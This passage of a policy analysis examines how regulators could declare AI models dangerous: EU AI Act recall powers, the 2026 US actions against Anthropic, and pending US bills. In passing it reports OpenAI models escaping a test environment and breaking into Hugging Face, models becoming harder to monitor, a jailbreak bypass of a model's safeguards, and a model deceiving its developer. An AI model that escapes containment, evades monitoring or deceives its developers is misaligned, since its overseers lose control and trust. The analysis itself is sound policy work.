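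The Commission has three further powers, described in the German trade article *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). Under Article 91 it can demand documents and information. Under Article 92 it can test the model itself or have experts test it, and require the company to give access. Under Article 93 it can ask the company to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. Withdrawal stops further supply, and a recall also reaches customers who already have the model. A recall would do little about a model whose files anyone could download, since copies would remain on private computers.

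Under Article 93, the Commission may ask for measures to reduce a risk only where its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level. It may ask for restriction, withdrawal or recall wherever that is "necessary and appropriate", a condition that applies to every measure in the article. Read literally, the Commission needs more evidence to demand a safeguard than to demand a recall. A court would probably reject that reading, because EU law requires every measure to be proportionate, and a recall is the harshest one available. But anyone copying the scheme should attach the evidence test to the recall power explicitly.

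Before using Article 93, the Commission usually opens a "structured dialogue", in which the company can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. The Act does not require this step, so the Commission can skip it to act quickly. If the company refuses a measure, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers cover any company offering a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters, and refusing an information request is itself a ground for a fine (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

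### The first four months of enforcement

The duties on companies began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. On 24 August the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models, sent its first formal requests for information, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies with models in the systemic-risk class got extra questions. More than 30 companies received requests, but Cornelißen reports that most had not yet been in informal contact with the office. The Commission hasn't said whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among them.

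On 11 September, after several incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary". By November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about their incidents and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The newsletter, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, also covers an open letter in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urge the EU to follow the requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

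The Commission does not appear to have recalled a model, designated one below the computing threshold or granted an exception to one above it. It is also unclear which models are classed as having systemic risk. Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) named Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral as companies affected by the model rules. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of the models with systemic risk, but in September it would not say which versions of the companies' models were available in the EU. No company seems to have sued over a classification. The first dispute over generative AI at the EU's highest court concerns the rights of press publishers, according to Pliauškaitė's *Notes from the IAPP Europe* (3 December).

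The incidents of 2026 also exposed a gap in how the Act covers models before release. The Act doesn't treat models as general-purpose models while they are used for research, development or prototyping before going on the market, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals. In July, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarizes a New York Times report that the breach was hard to pursue because the Act generally exempts testing before release, and that the AI Office had only about 40 people in its safety unit. Because the two-week notice can fall due before release, the Commission may know that a powerful model is coming but still have an uncertain legal basis for acting on what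 the model does in the laboratory.

### What EU judges would ask for

A company would challenge a classification or a recall in the General Court in Luxembourg, normally within two months. Filing a case does not suspend the decision, though the company can ask the court to suspend it.

The leading case on precaution is about virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers mixed into feed to make animals grow faster. In December 1998 EU ministers banned it and three others, fearing that resistant bacteria would pass from animals to people and make related human medicines less effective. The evidence was incomplete, and the EU's own scientific committee on animal nutrition had advised that the drug posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, the country that had raised the concern. Pfizer, the only company making the drug, sued. The court refused to suspend the ban and upheld it in 2002.

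The judges in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* held that EU institutions don't have to wait until a risk is fully proven, but may not act on a "purely hypothetical" one, meaning a conjecture that science has not backed up. The institutions need as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow, and if they reject their own experts' advice, they must give reasons of a comparable scientific standard. Within those limits, the court looked only for manifest errors. This is close to Judge Wright's approach to leaded gasoline, although the European judges set out the minimum requirements more clearly.

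Under this test, the Commission could probably defend a recall based on evaluations showing that a model can carry out attacks, even if nobody had yet suffered one. It would probably lose if its only evidence was that the model had been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, since the amount of computing power does not indicate any particular harm.

The classification itself is much easier to defend, as a court challenge by the online retailer Zalando showed. The EU's Digital Services Act imposes extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, on the assumption that size brings systemic risk. In 2023 the Commission counted more than 83 million users for Zalando. The company argued that only about 31 million should count, because the law is aimed at content from outsiders and many customers bought only Zalando's own stock. In September 2025 the General Court ruled that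 the Commission was entitled to count them all, because Zalando could not show which of the 83 million had seen other sellers' offers. Zalando said it would appeal.

An AI company with poor records of its training runs could lose the same way. A lack of evidence protected the benzene industry and ephedra sellers, but under a presumption it counts against the company that should have had that evidence.

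The AI Act's wording for exceptions closely follows another EU law, the Digital Markets Act, which presumes that the largest platforms are "gatekeepers" unless they show that "exceptionally" they are not. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, argued that it was a challenger to bigger companies, but lost in the General Court in 2024. After a five-month investigation, the Commission exempted Apple's messaging service iMessage and Microsoft's search engine Bing and browser Edge. An AI company therefore has some chance of an exception, but it would need strong evidence about its own model.

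### Why the number ages

Several American bills and state laws also use compute thresholds, which are quick to apply and leave little to argue about in court. But regulators have to rely on the companies for the count. The open letter in November asked the EU to build the capacity to check the companies' claims about computation and evaluation results.

The more serious problem is that the same amount of computation produces more capable models each year. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods triple what developers get from each operation annually. After three years, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that originally needed 27 times as much, 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer could also match the original 10²⁵ FLOP model with about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, far below the threshold.

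A fixed threshold therefore becomes too low to single out the most advanced models, because models well behind them also pass it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would pass it within months. The threshold also becomes too high to identify which models could help someone commit a particular harm, because models trained with less computing power become capable enough.

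Raising the threshold fixes only the first error and makes the second worse. France and Germany wanted it higher to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), while the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported revising it and adding a rebuttal mechanism. If the threshold moved to 10²⁶, a model at 3 × 10²⁵ would leave the class without having become any safer, because the Act's definition ranks models against each other. Dropping the model makes sense if society has adapted to what it can do, for example by repairing the software flaws it can find, but much less sense if the danger is that it can help someone make a pathogen.

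The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, but sets no date. In February 2026 an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April the Commission had not committed to a change, and the official text still set the threshold at 10²⁵ on 27 July. Without a deadline, this duty to revise has the same weakness as the EPA's duty to decide on greenhouse gases after 2007.

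*Regulating Uncertainty*, a law journal article (Carey, 2025), argues that "systemic risk" in the Act is less a concrete threshold than a stand-in for how little anyone knows about these models. That description is fair, but the objection is weaker than it sounds while the label only triggers testing, reporting and security requirements. A company classified by mistake loses some money and staff time, and the required tests would reveal the mistake. The same vagueness would be hard to justify as the basis for a recall.

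For small but dangerous models, the Act relies on designation, which requires the Commission to assess a model's abilities and give reasons. Designation is the Act's closest equivalent to an American finding of danger, and it requires expert staff and evidence about models that no company has reported. The February note listed work on the systemic-risk criteria among the tasks the Commission could postpone.

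## The US orders against Anthropic in 2026: danger declared under procurement and export law

The US government has no AI statute, but in 2026 it twice restricted the AI company Anthropic on grounds of national security. In March the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" under laws on government purchasing. In June the Commerce Department used export law to bar foreigners from Anthropic's two most capable models, and within hours the company switched both off for everyone. The purchasing laws require a written finding that meets several conditions, while the export order required only a private letter.

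### What the purchasing laws require

Anthropic makes the Claude models, which American defence and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. Its terms for military customers ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In late 2025 the Defense Department demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses" instead, and on 26 February 2026 Anthropic refused.

The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that he was directing his department to label the company a supply-chain risk, and that no military contractor could do any business with it. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out this chronology. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March.

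He relied on two laws. The older one, from 2010, lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security computer systems. It defines the risk as one that an "adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system. Before excluding anyone, the Secretary must:

- consult the department's procurement officials
- determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available
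- notify congressional committees, telling them which milder measures he considered and why they would not do

The department's regulations also call for a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence. The condition about milder measures resembles the "least burdensome" test that defeated the first asbestos ban.

The newer law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. A company excluded under the act can petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

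Hegseth's evidence was a four-page memo dated 2 March by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Michael argued that the company wanted a veto over military operations and could disable or alter Claude during them. He added that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

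The danger Michael described was that a supplier might stop its product from doing what the military wanted, so limits that Anthropic had defended as safety measures became evidence against it. He did not claim that Claude endangered the public.

### Two courts, two definitions

Anthropic sued in California under the 2010 law. Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the label on 26 March, 17 days after the company filed, and ruled against the government on 27 August.

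The main fear in Michael's memo rested on a misunderstanding of the technology. Nobody disputed Anthropic's evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the military has installed it, or that the department tests each new version before installing it. The government stopped arguing that the company could interfere during an operation, and argued instead that it might secretly poison a future version. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, which left only the department's lack of "trust" in Anthropic.

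Lin held that the 2010 law covers covert sabotage, not open insistence on contract terms. She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. He declared that no milder measure was available but discussed none, and the identical notices he sent to six committees didn't discuss any either. The risk assessment came from Michael, although the regulations named a different official.

The government's other behaviour also hurt its case. Three days before announcing the label, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions, which would have meant treating Claude as essential to national security. The day after the determination, Michael emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the label was unconstitutional retaliation for criticizing the government, and that Anthropic had a right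 to notice and a chance to respond before it was imposed. She left the department free to buy AI from other companies.

The challenge under the 2018 law had the opposite result. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the label while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's database entry *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In June the department reconsidered the label and kept it (Foretek 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*).

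On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the label by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from performing national security tasks, as Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

Katsas's reading of "manipulate" decided much of the case. He took the word to mean only "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and required no bad motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant deceptive acts of subversion by "nefarious actors". Under the majority's reading, she wrote, any contractor willing and able to enforce licence terms the department dislikes becomes a supply-chain risk. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes both opinions. It was published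 by CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

| | 2010 law | 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal trial court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Does the risk have to involve hostile intent? | Yes | No |
| Weight given to the department's view | Not enough to make up for missing evidence of likely sabotage | "more deference" on national security |
| Result | Label unlawful, 27 August | Label upheld, 25 September |

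The different wording explains part of the split. The 2010 law names an "adversary", and its verb "subvert" is more obviously hostile than "manipulate" in the 2018 law. But even in the 2018 law, "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage and malice, which favours Henderson's reading. Katsas has a practical point, since a system that refuses an order mid-battle does the same harm whatever its maker's motives. But the ordinary remedy is to stop buying the system. The government told Lin that this would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor, but Michael's memo had not mentioned that problem.

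For now the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he had skipped the notice the 2018 law requires, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), a blog report. The full court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to the rehearing.

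### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic's Mythos 5 model has strong cybersecurity abilities. Fable 5 is the same technology with safeguards meant to keep ordinary users from reaching those abilities. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, ten days after President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary testing of new models.

The export order against Anthropic was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's export bureau uses to tell one company, in private, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement applies at once, without public comment. The department has used these letters fairly regularly to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

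Lutnick required a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could have access to either model. For foreigners inside the United States, he relied on the deemed-export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to them as exporting it to their home country. Permanent residents are exempt, but a Canadian engineer working in Anthropic's own offices on a temporary visa would need a licence.

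Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models worldwide that evening, including for Americans, whom the order did not cover. Its other models stayed available.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter exempting certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The exemption covered known organizations that defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5, a more heavily safeguarded product for the general public, remained unavailable.

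The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, 19 days after the letter. For some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, it now falls back to the older, less powerful Opus 4.8 (RANE (2026)).

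### What each side said about the flaw

The government's account comes mainly from David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser. He said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a way around Fable's safeguards that made a "cyber weapon" operable. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and acted only when the company refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents Sacks's account alongside Anthropic's. Rozenshtein, a law professor, had filed a brief supporting the company against the Pentagon.

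Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow flaw. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which Fable found a few minor, already known software vulnerabilities. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same ones without a bypass. Anthropic added that testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a method that broadly defeats them, and that it had received only verbal evidence from the government.

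The two sides disagree more about how much a bypass enabled than about whether one existed. A third party could have tested the first question by comparing what Fable did with the bypass to what it did without it and to what GPT-5.5 did. Officials did not publish such a comparison with the order.

Both sides also had reasons to slant their accounts. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Sacks had been attacking the company for some time. The security commitments and the restrictions on Fable's coding suggest that the safeguards could have been better. But a company that has just lost its two best products would probably accept such terms even if it thought the flaw trivial.

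Some observers blamed the company's own marketing. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who said that a government will eventually believe a company that keeps describing its product as a munition. Anthropic had called Mythos too dangerous for broad release. A regulator could reasonably treat that as evidence about Mythos, but it is much weaker evidence about Fable, because the dispute there was over its safeguards.

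### Is remote use of a model an export?

A person who uses Fable sends a request to computers that Anthropic controls and receives an answer. The user never gets the model's weights, the billions of learned numbers needed to run a copy. The legality of the order depended largely on whether this exchange counts as a "release" of technology.

The Commerce Department's past positions suggest that export control does not cover remote access. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, its export bureau treated remote use of software as outside export control if no technology or source code was transferred. In 2016 the bureau said that potential access to technology is not a release. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export control to remote access. The House would have had little reason to pass it if the law already covered such access.

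Of the government's three possible replies, the easiest to defend concerned foreign employees who handle the weights themselves, since the weights are plainly technology. But a rule limited to weights would not cover ordinary customers, and it could exclude some of the researchers needed to repair the flaw.

The second reply concerns distillation, in which a rival lab sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares distillation to reverse engineering. Skilled people can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct a program's source code from its finished version, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes finished programs. The article argues that if the possibility of reverse engineering doesn't make sharing a finished program a controlled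 release, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make access to a model one either.

Rozenshtein raised the third possibility, that some individual answers are exports. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and instructions for building an attack tool might qualify. This seems to be the government's best argument about ordinary users. But it supports controlling only the dangerous answers, while Lutnick restricted the whole models and didn't identify any controlled item that the answers would help someone build.

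The regulation Lutnick cited in the letter concerns military intelligence services in a limited group of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but he applied it to every foreigner in the world. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the public record gave him some reason to worry about hostile intelligence services, but they found no precedent for requiring licences worldwide on that ground.

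Lutnick also cited a provision for interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The provision fits a new AI model better but doesn't settle whether remote use is an export. Courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so the department would have to persuade a judge that its new interpretation is the best one.

No judge had ruled on that question when the controls ended. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, had sued on 23 June to overturn the order, and the department lifted it a week later. The government could therefore use the same theory against another company.

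### What a statutory finding would have changed

The main argument for a threshold finding in these two cases is that it makes arbitrary action harder, because officials have to state the danger, measure it against a test that predates the dispute, and defend their reasons to a judge. Anthropic, which has its own proposal for an AI law, wrote on 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

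Commerce never announced how serious a bypass had to be to force a model off the market. Anthropic argued that if one narrow bypass were enough, no company could release a frontier model, because every safeguard in the industry has such flaws. If the test had been whether Fable added to what attackers could already do, the comparison with GPT-5.5 would have been central evidence. If the test had been whether a model contributes to a danger, as under the Clean Air Act, the same comparison might have led to restrictions on both models. Under either test, the company would have known beforehand what its safeguards had to achieve.

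In mid-June the government reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with comparable abilities. The order against Anthropic therefore looked like a continuation of the Pentagon dispute, especially after Hegseth publicly celebrated it. The treatment became less one-sided on 26 June, when OpenAI agreed to a government request to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners (Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). But that request came before a wide release, whereas the order forced Anthropic to withdraw a product already in use. A finding about an ability, such as breaking into networks without help, would apply to every model that has it.

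The Pentagon case shows why a written record matters. Because the law required a written determination, Lin could compare Michael's four pages with the government's later arguments and see that its reasons had changed. The public learned the terms of the June order only because Bloomberg obtained the letter and published it four days later. An AI agency could not publish everything, since a working bypass is useful to attackers, but it could publish its conclusion and test results and show the method only to the company and the court.

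A short written reply from Anthropic could have corrected Michael's mistake about how installed models work before Hegseth signed anything. In an August 2026 case about the Chinese sensor maker Hesai, the D.C. Circuit held that the government must normally disclose its unclassified evidence and accept a written reply before it labels a company a national security risk. It can skip this step if it shows a particular need for urgency. According to Sacks, officials talked to Anthropic before the June order, but those conversations left no public evidence of what each side knew.

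The strongest objection is delay. If Sacks was right, even a few weeks of hearings would have left a cyber weapon available to anyone with an account. The Drug Enforcement Administration's emergency procedure requires 30 days' notice, which is longer than the export dispute lasted. A statute would therefore need an imminent-hazard power like the one used against the diabetes drug phenformin, with a hearing soon after the order. A company can switch a hosted model off and on again in hours, so that hearing could take place within days.

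A power designed for AI would also allow a remedy that fits the danger. Export law let Lutnick restrict access by nationality, but an American criminal could misuse a bypass as easily as a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to verify its users' nationality, it could have kept Fable running for every American while the flaw remained. An AI regulator could have ordered the company to switch off the risky ability for all users and leave the rest of the model running.

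The Pentagon case is also a reason not to expect too much from a formal finding. Hegseth announced his conclusion four days before he produced the required finding, which copied the statute's phrases. Two appeals judges upheld it under the 2018 law. Lin's ruling against it rested partly on constitutional rights that would have protected Anthropic even if the statute had required no finding.

The rules that constrained Hegseth were specific. The 2010 law contains the word "adversary" and a duty to discuss milder measures, and the department's own regulation determines which official assesses the risk. A law that required only a finding that a model "endangers national security" would give a company much less basis for a challenge, particularly before judges who defer heavily on such questions. Congress could name the tests an agency must run, require someone outside the contract negotiations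 to run them, and prohibit using a company's public criticism as evidence of danger. That prohibition alone would have removed a good part of Michael's memo.

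## US bills and state laws, 2025 and 2026: who would decide that an AI model is dangerous

Congress has not passed any of the AI safety bills its members have written since 2025. Bills still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Several of the bills use California's definition of a catastrophe: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. That definition sets no minimum probability. The bills also differ on who should judge whether a model is dangerous enough.

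| Text | Who judges the danger | Test | What could follow | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | The company | Its own published safety framework | Fines | Passed |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Nobody | Taking part in federal tests | No release without taking part | In a Senate committee since September 2025 |
| Great American AI Act | The company | Its own risk thresholds | Fines | June draft, partly replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
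| FRONTIER Act, July text | Commerce Secretary | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Suspension for 45 days, then 90 at a time | In House committees; one sponsor has a revised version |
| Homeland Security bill | Department of Homeland Security | Capable of "catastrophic harm" | Shutdown | Introduced in July 2026 |
| Senate negotiators' plan | The government, details unsettled | Unsafe | Blocked release, with a challenge in federal court | Talks stalled in September |
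| Anthropic's framework | The company or an outside evaluator | "Significant risk of catastrophic harm" | Fines or limits on the model | Anthropic is lobbying for a bill |
| MONITOR Act | Commerce regulator, with private verifiers | Approval before release | No release without approval | Introduced on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce Secretary, with government testers | Government safety standards | Blocked release or emergency halt | Discussion draft |

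### State laws and White House agreements

California's law applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new frontier model, and tell the state about serious incidents. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. No official has to find a model dangerous, because the state mostly enforces the company's own promises. The drawback is that a company with a loose framework can legally release a model that a stricter company would hold back.

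The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have gone further by banning the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The developer would have judged the risk first, and a court could have judged it afterwards. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after lawmakers agreed to changes that brought it close to California's law and removed the ban. Illinois passed its bill shortly before the federal draft of June 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

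President Trump's June order on voluntary reviews ruled out any reading that would create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group, argues that the administration created a licensing system anyway, and cites the export letter sent to Anthropic ten days after the order. That seems a fair description of the effect, but an ordinary licensing law would give an applicant a test to meet and a refusal it could challenge. After the export letter, members of Congress from both parties had to ask the Commerce Department what evidentiary thresholds it had applied, according to the Office of Rep. Liccardo.

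In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a four-point plan built around independent audits and internal controls. On 3 December the administration's AI task force and the companies agreed on deadlines, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reports January dates for control standards and board reviews. The auditors could gather much of the evidence that a later regulator would need. But the accord isn't legally binding, so an audit that found problems would not by itself let anyone stop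 a model.

### Testing without a verdict

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate in September 2025. The bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme for models above a compute threshold. Developers would have to submit their models before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* puts the fines for non-compliance at a minimum of $1 million a day. The Energy Secretary would need Congress's approval to redefine which models the law covers.

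Under the bill, a developer would have to take part in the tests, but its model would not have to pass them. The tests would give Congress evidence for a permanent law, and until one passed, a model with alarming results could still be sold. The Energy Department would avoid the kind of dispute over proof that OSHA lost on benzene, but every hard decision would be left to Congress, which took almost seven and a half years to make the fentanyl order permanent. The bill is still in committee. In September 2026 its sponsors were pressing congressional leaders for a vote, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

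The Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft, came out on 4 June 2026. Its lead authors were Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish frameworks stating whether their models could pose a catastrophic risk and the thresholds they used to decide. Violations would cost up to $1 million a day. As in California, each developer would decide for itself whether its models were dangerous.

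### The FRONTIER Act's emergency finding

Seven weeks later Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, which Capitol Releases' *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* describes as an update of the draft's Commerce provisions. It kept the published frameworks and added a threshold finding. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model after finding in writing that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out the procedure:

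1. On a preliminary determination, the Secretary may issue a provisional order. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step by explaining in writing why the danger is too urgent.
2. The company has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to show the company the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it.
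3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To keep the restriction, the Secretary must make the full finding and issue a final order while the provisional one is still in effect.
4. A final order lasts 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time.

The Secretary could not issue a second provisional order against the same activity without materially different facts. This would prevent repeated extensions like those that kept the temporary fentanyl order in effect.

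Companies would get much less help from the courts at the start, because no judge could review a provisional order before a final one existed, except on constitutional grounds. The hearing would take place inside the Commerce Department, before the Secretary or an officer the Secretary picks. The federal trial court in Washington would review final orders under the lenient arbitrary-and-capricious test. Anthropic's Fable model was offline for 19 days in June, and a provisional order of similar length could begin and end before any court looked at the evidence. The Secretary would have to send Congress a copy of the order within three days, but would have to publish only final ones.

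The definition of an "imminent" catastrophic risk is loose, because it covers any risk that is "present or impending". Read literally, it includes a risk that exists now even if the harm is years away. A model with a small chance of helping someone release a pathogen in 2035 would present that risk today. In the phenformin case the government had to meet a much stricter test, showing that serious harm was likely to occur before the ordinary procedure could end. A judge might still give some weight to the everyday meaning of "imminent", but courts usually follow a definition that Congress has written.

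Another part of the definition affects Anthropic's argument in June that rival models could find the same software flaws as Fable. The bill excludes information that is publicly available in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model", so a company apparently could not excuse its model by pointing to a competitor's. But a model counts as helping with a weapon only if it provides "assistance that is not publicly available", and that phrase has no exception for help from rival models. A company would argue that anything GPT-5.5 does for paying customers is publicly available. If lawmakers don't settle this question, a judge will have to.

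The bill adds a second test for the largest developers. They would hire independent verification organizations, private firms licensed by the Commerce Department, to check that their safeguards are good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a model brings its users $1 billion in benefits a year, a 1 percent yearly chance of catastrophe would outweigh those benefits only if the catastrophe cost more than $100 billion. A popular model would therefore nearly always pass. The emergency finding does not mention benefits, so it is the stricter test.

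According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), a verifier that determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The verifier also risks its licence if a model it approved turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had warned about the problem. That risk gives verifiers some reason to be strict with the AI companies they depend on for income.

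*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the act for letting officials raise the compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP but never lower it. As training methods improve, a dangerous model could fall below the threshold, and the Secretary could not act on it whatever the evidence. Another LessWrong post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, notes that three of the four events a company must report as critical safety incidents involve no harm, while the government can act only on large dangers. That mismatch seems less of a problem, because reports of a model deceiving its developer, for example, are the kind of evidence the Secretary would need for a finding.

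The bill would also make this section the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue over any other attempt to do so. Had this been law, Anthropic would have had a strong argument against the June letter, though the Commerce Department could have answered that it was concerned about foreign access rather than catastrophic risk.

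House leaders referred the bill to two committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists no action since. Trahan has produced a revised version without Obernolte, but the two are still talking.

### Danger defined by what a model can do

On the day the House received the FRONTIER Act, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and colleagues from both parties introduced a shorter bill. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that it would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down systems "deemed capable" of causing catastrophic harm. The sponsors cited the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Developers would have to build in a way to switch their systems off, and the department could order a shutdown only in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*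 (2026).

Evaluators can test a capability fairly directly, whereas a risk also depends on who uses the model, what safeguards surround it and how well the victims defend themselves. An agency would therefore find a capability test easier to satisfy, but the test may cover too much. Even a model with excellent safeguards still has the underlying ability, so a growing number of leading models could meet the test at once. The definition of an emergency would then have to be the main limit on the department, because otherwise officials could choose which company to shut down.

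### Anthropic's plan to limit the agency

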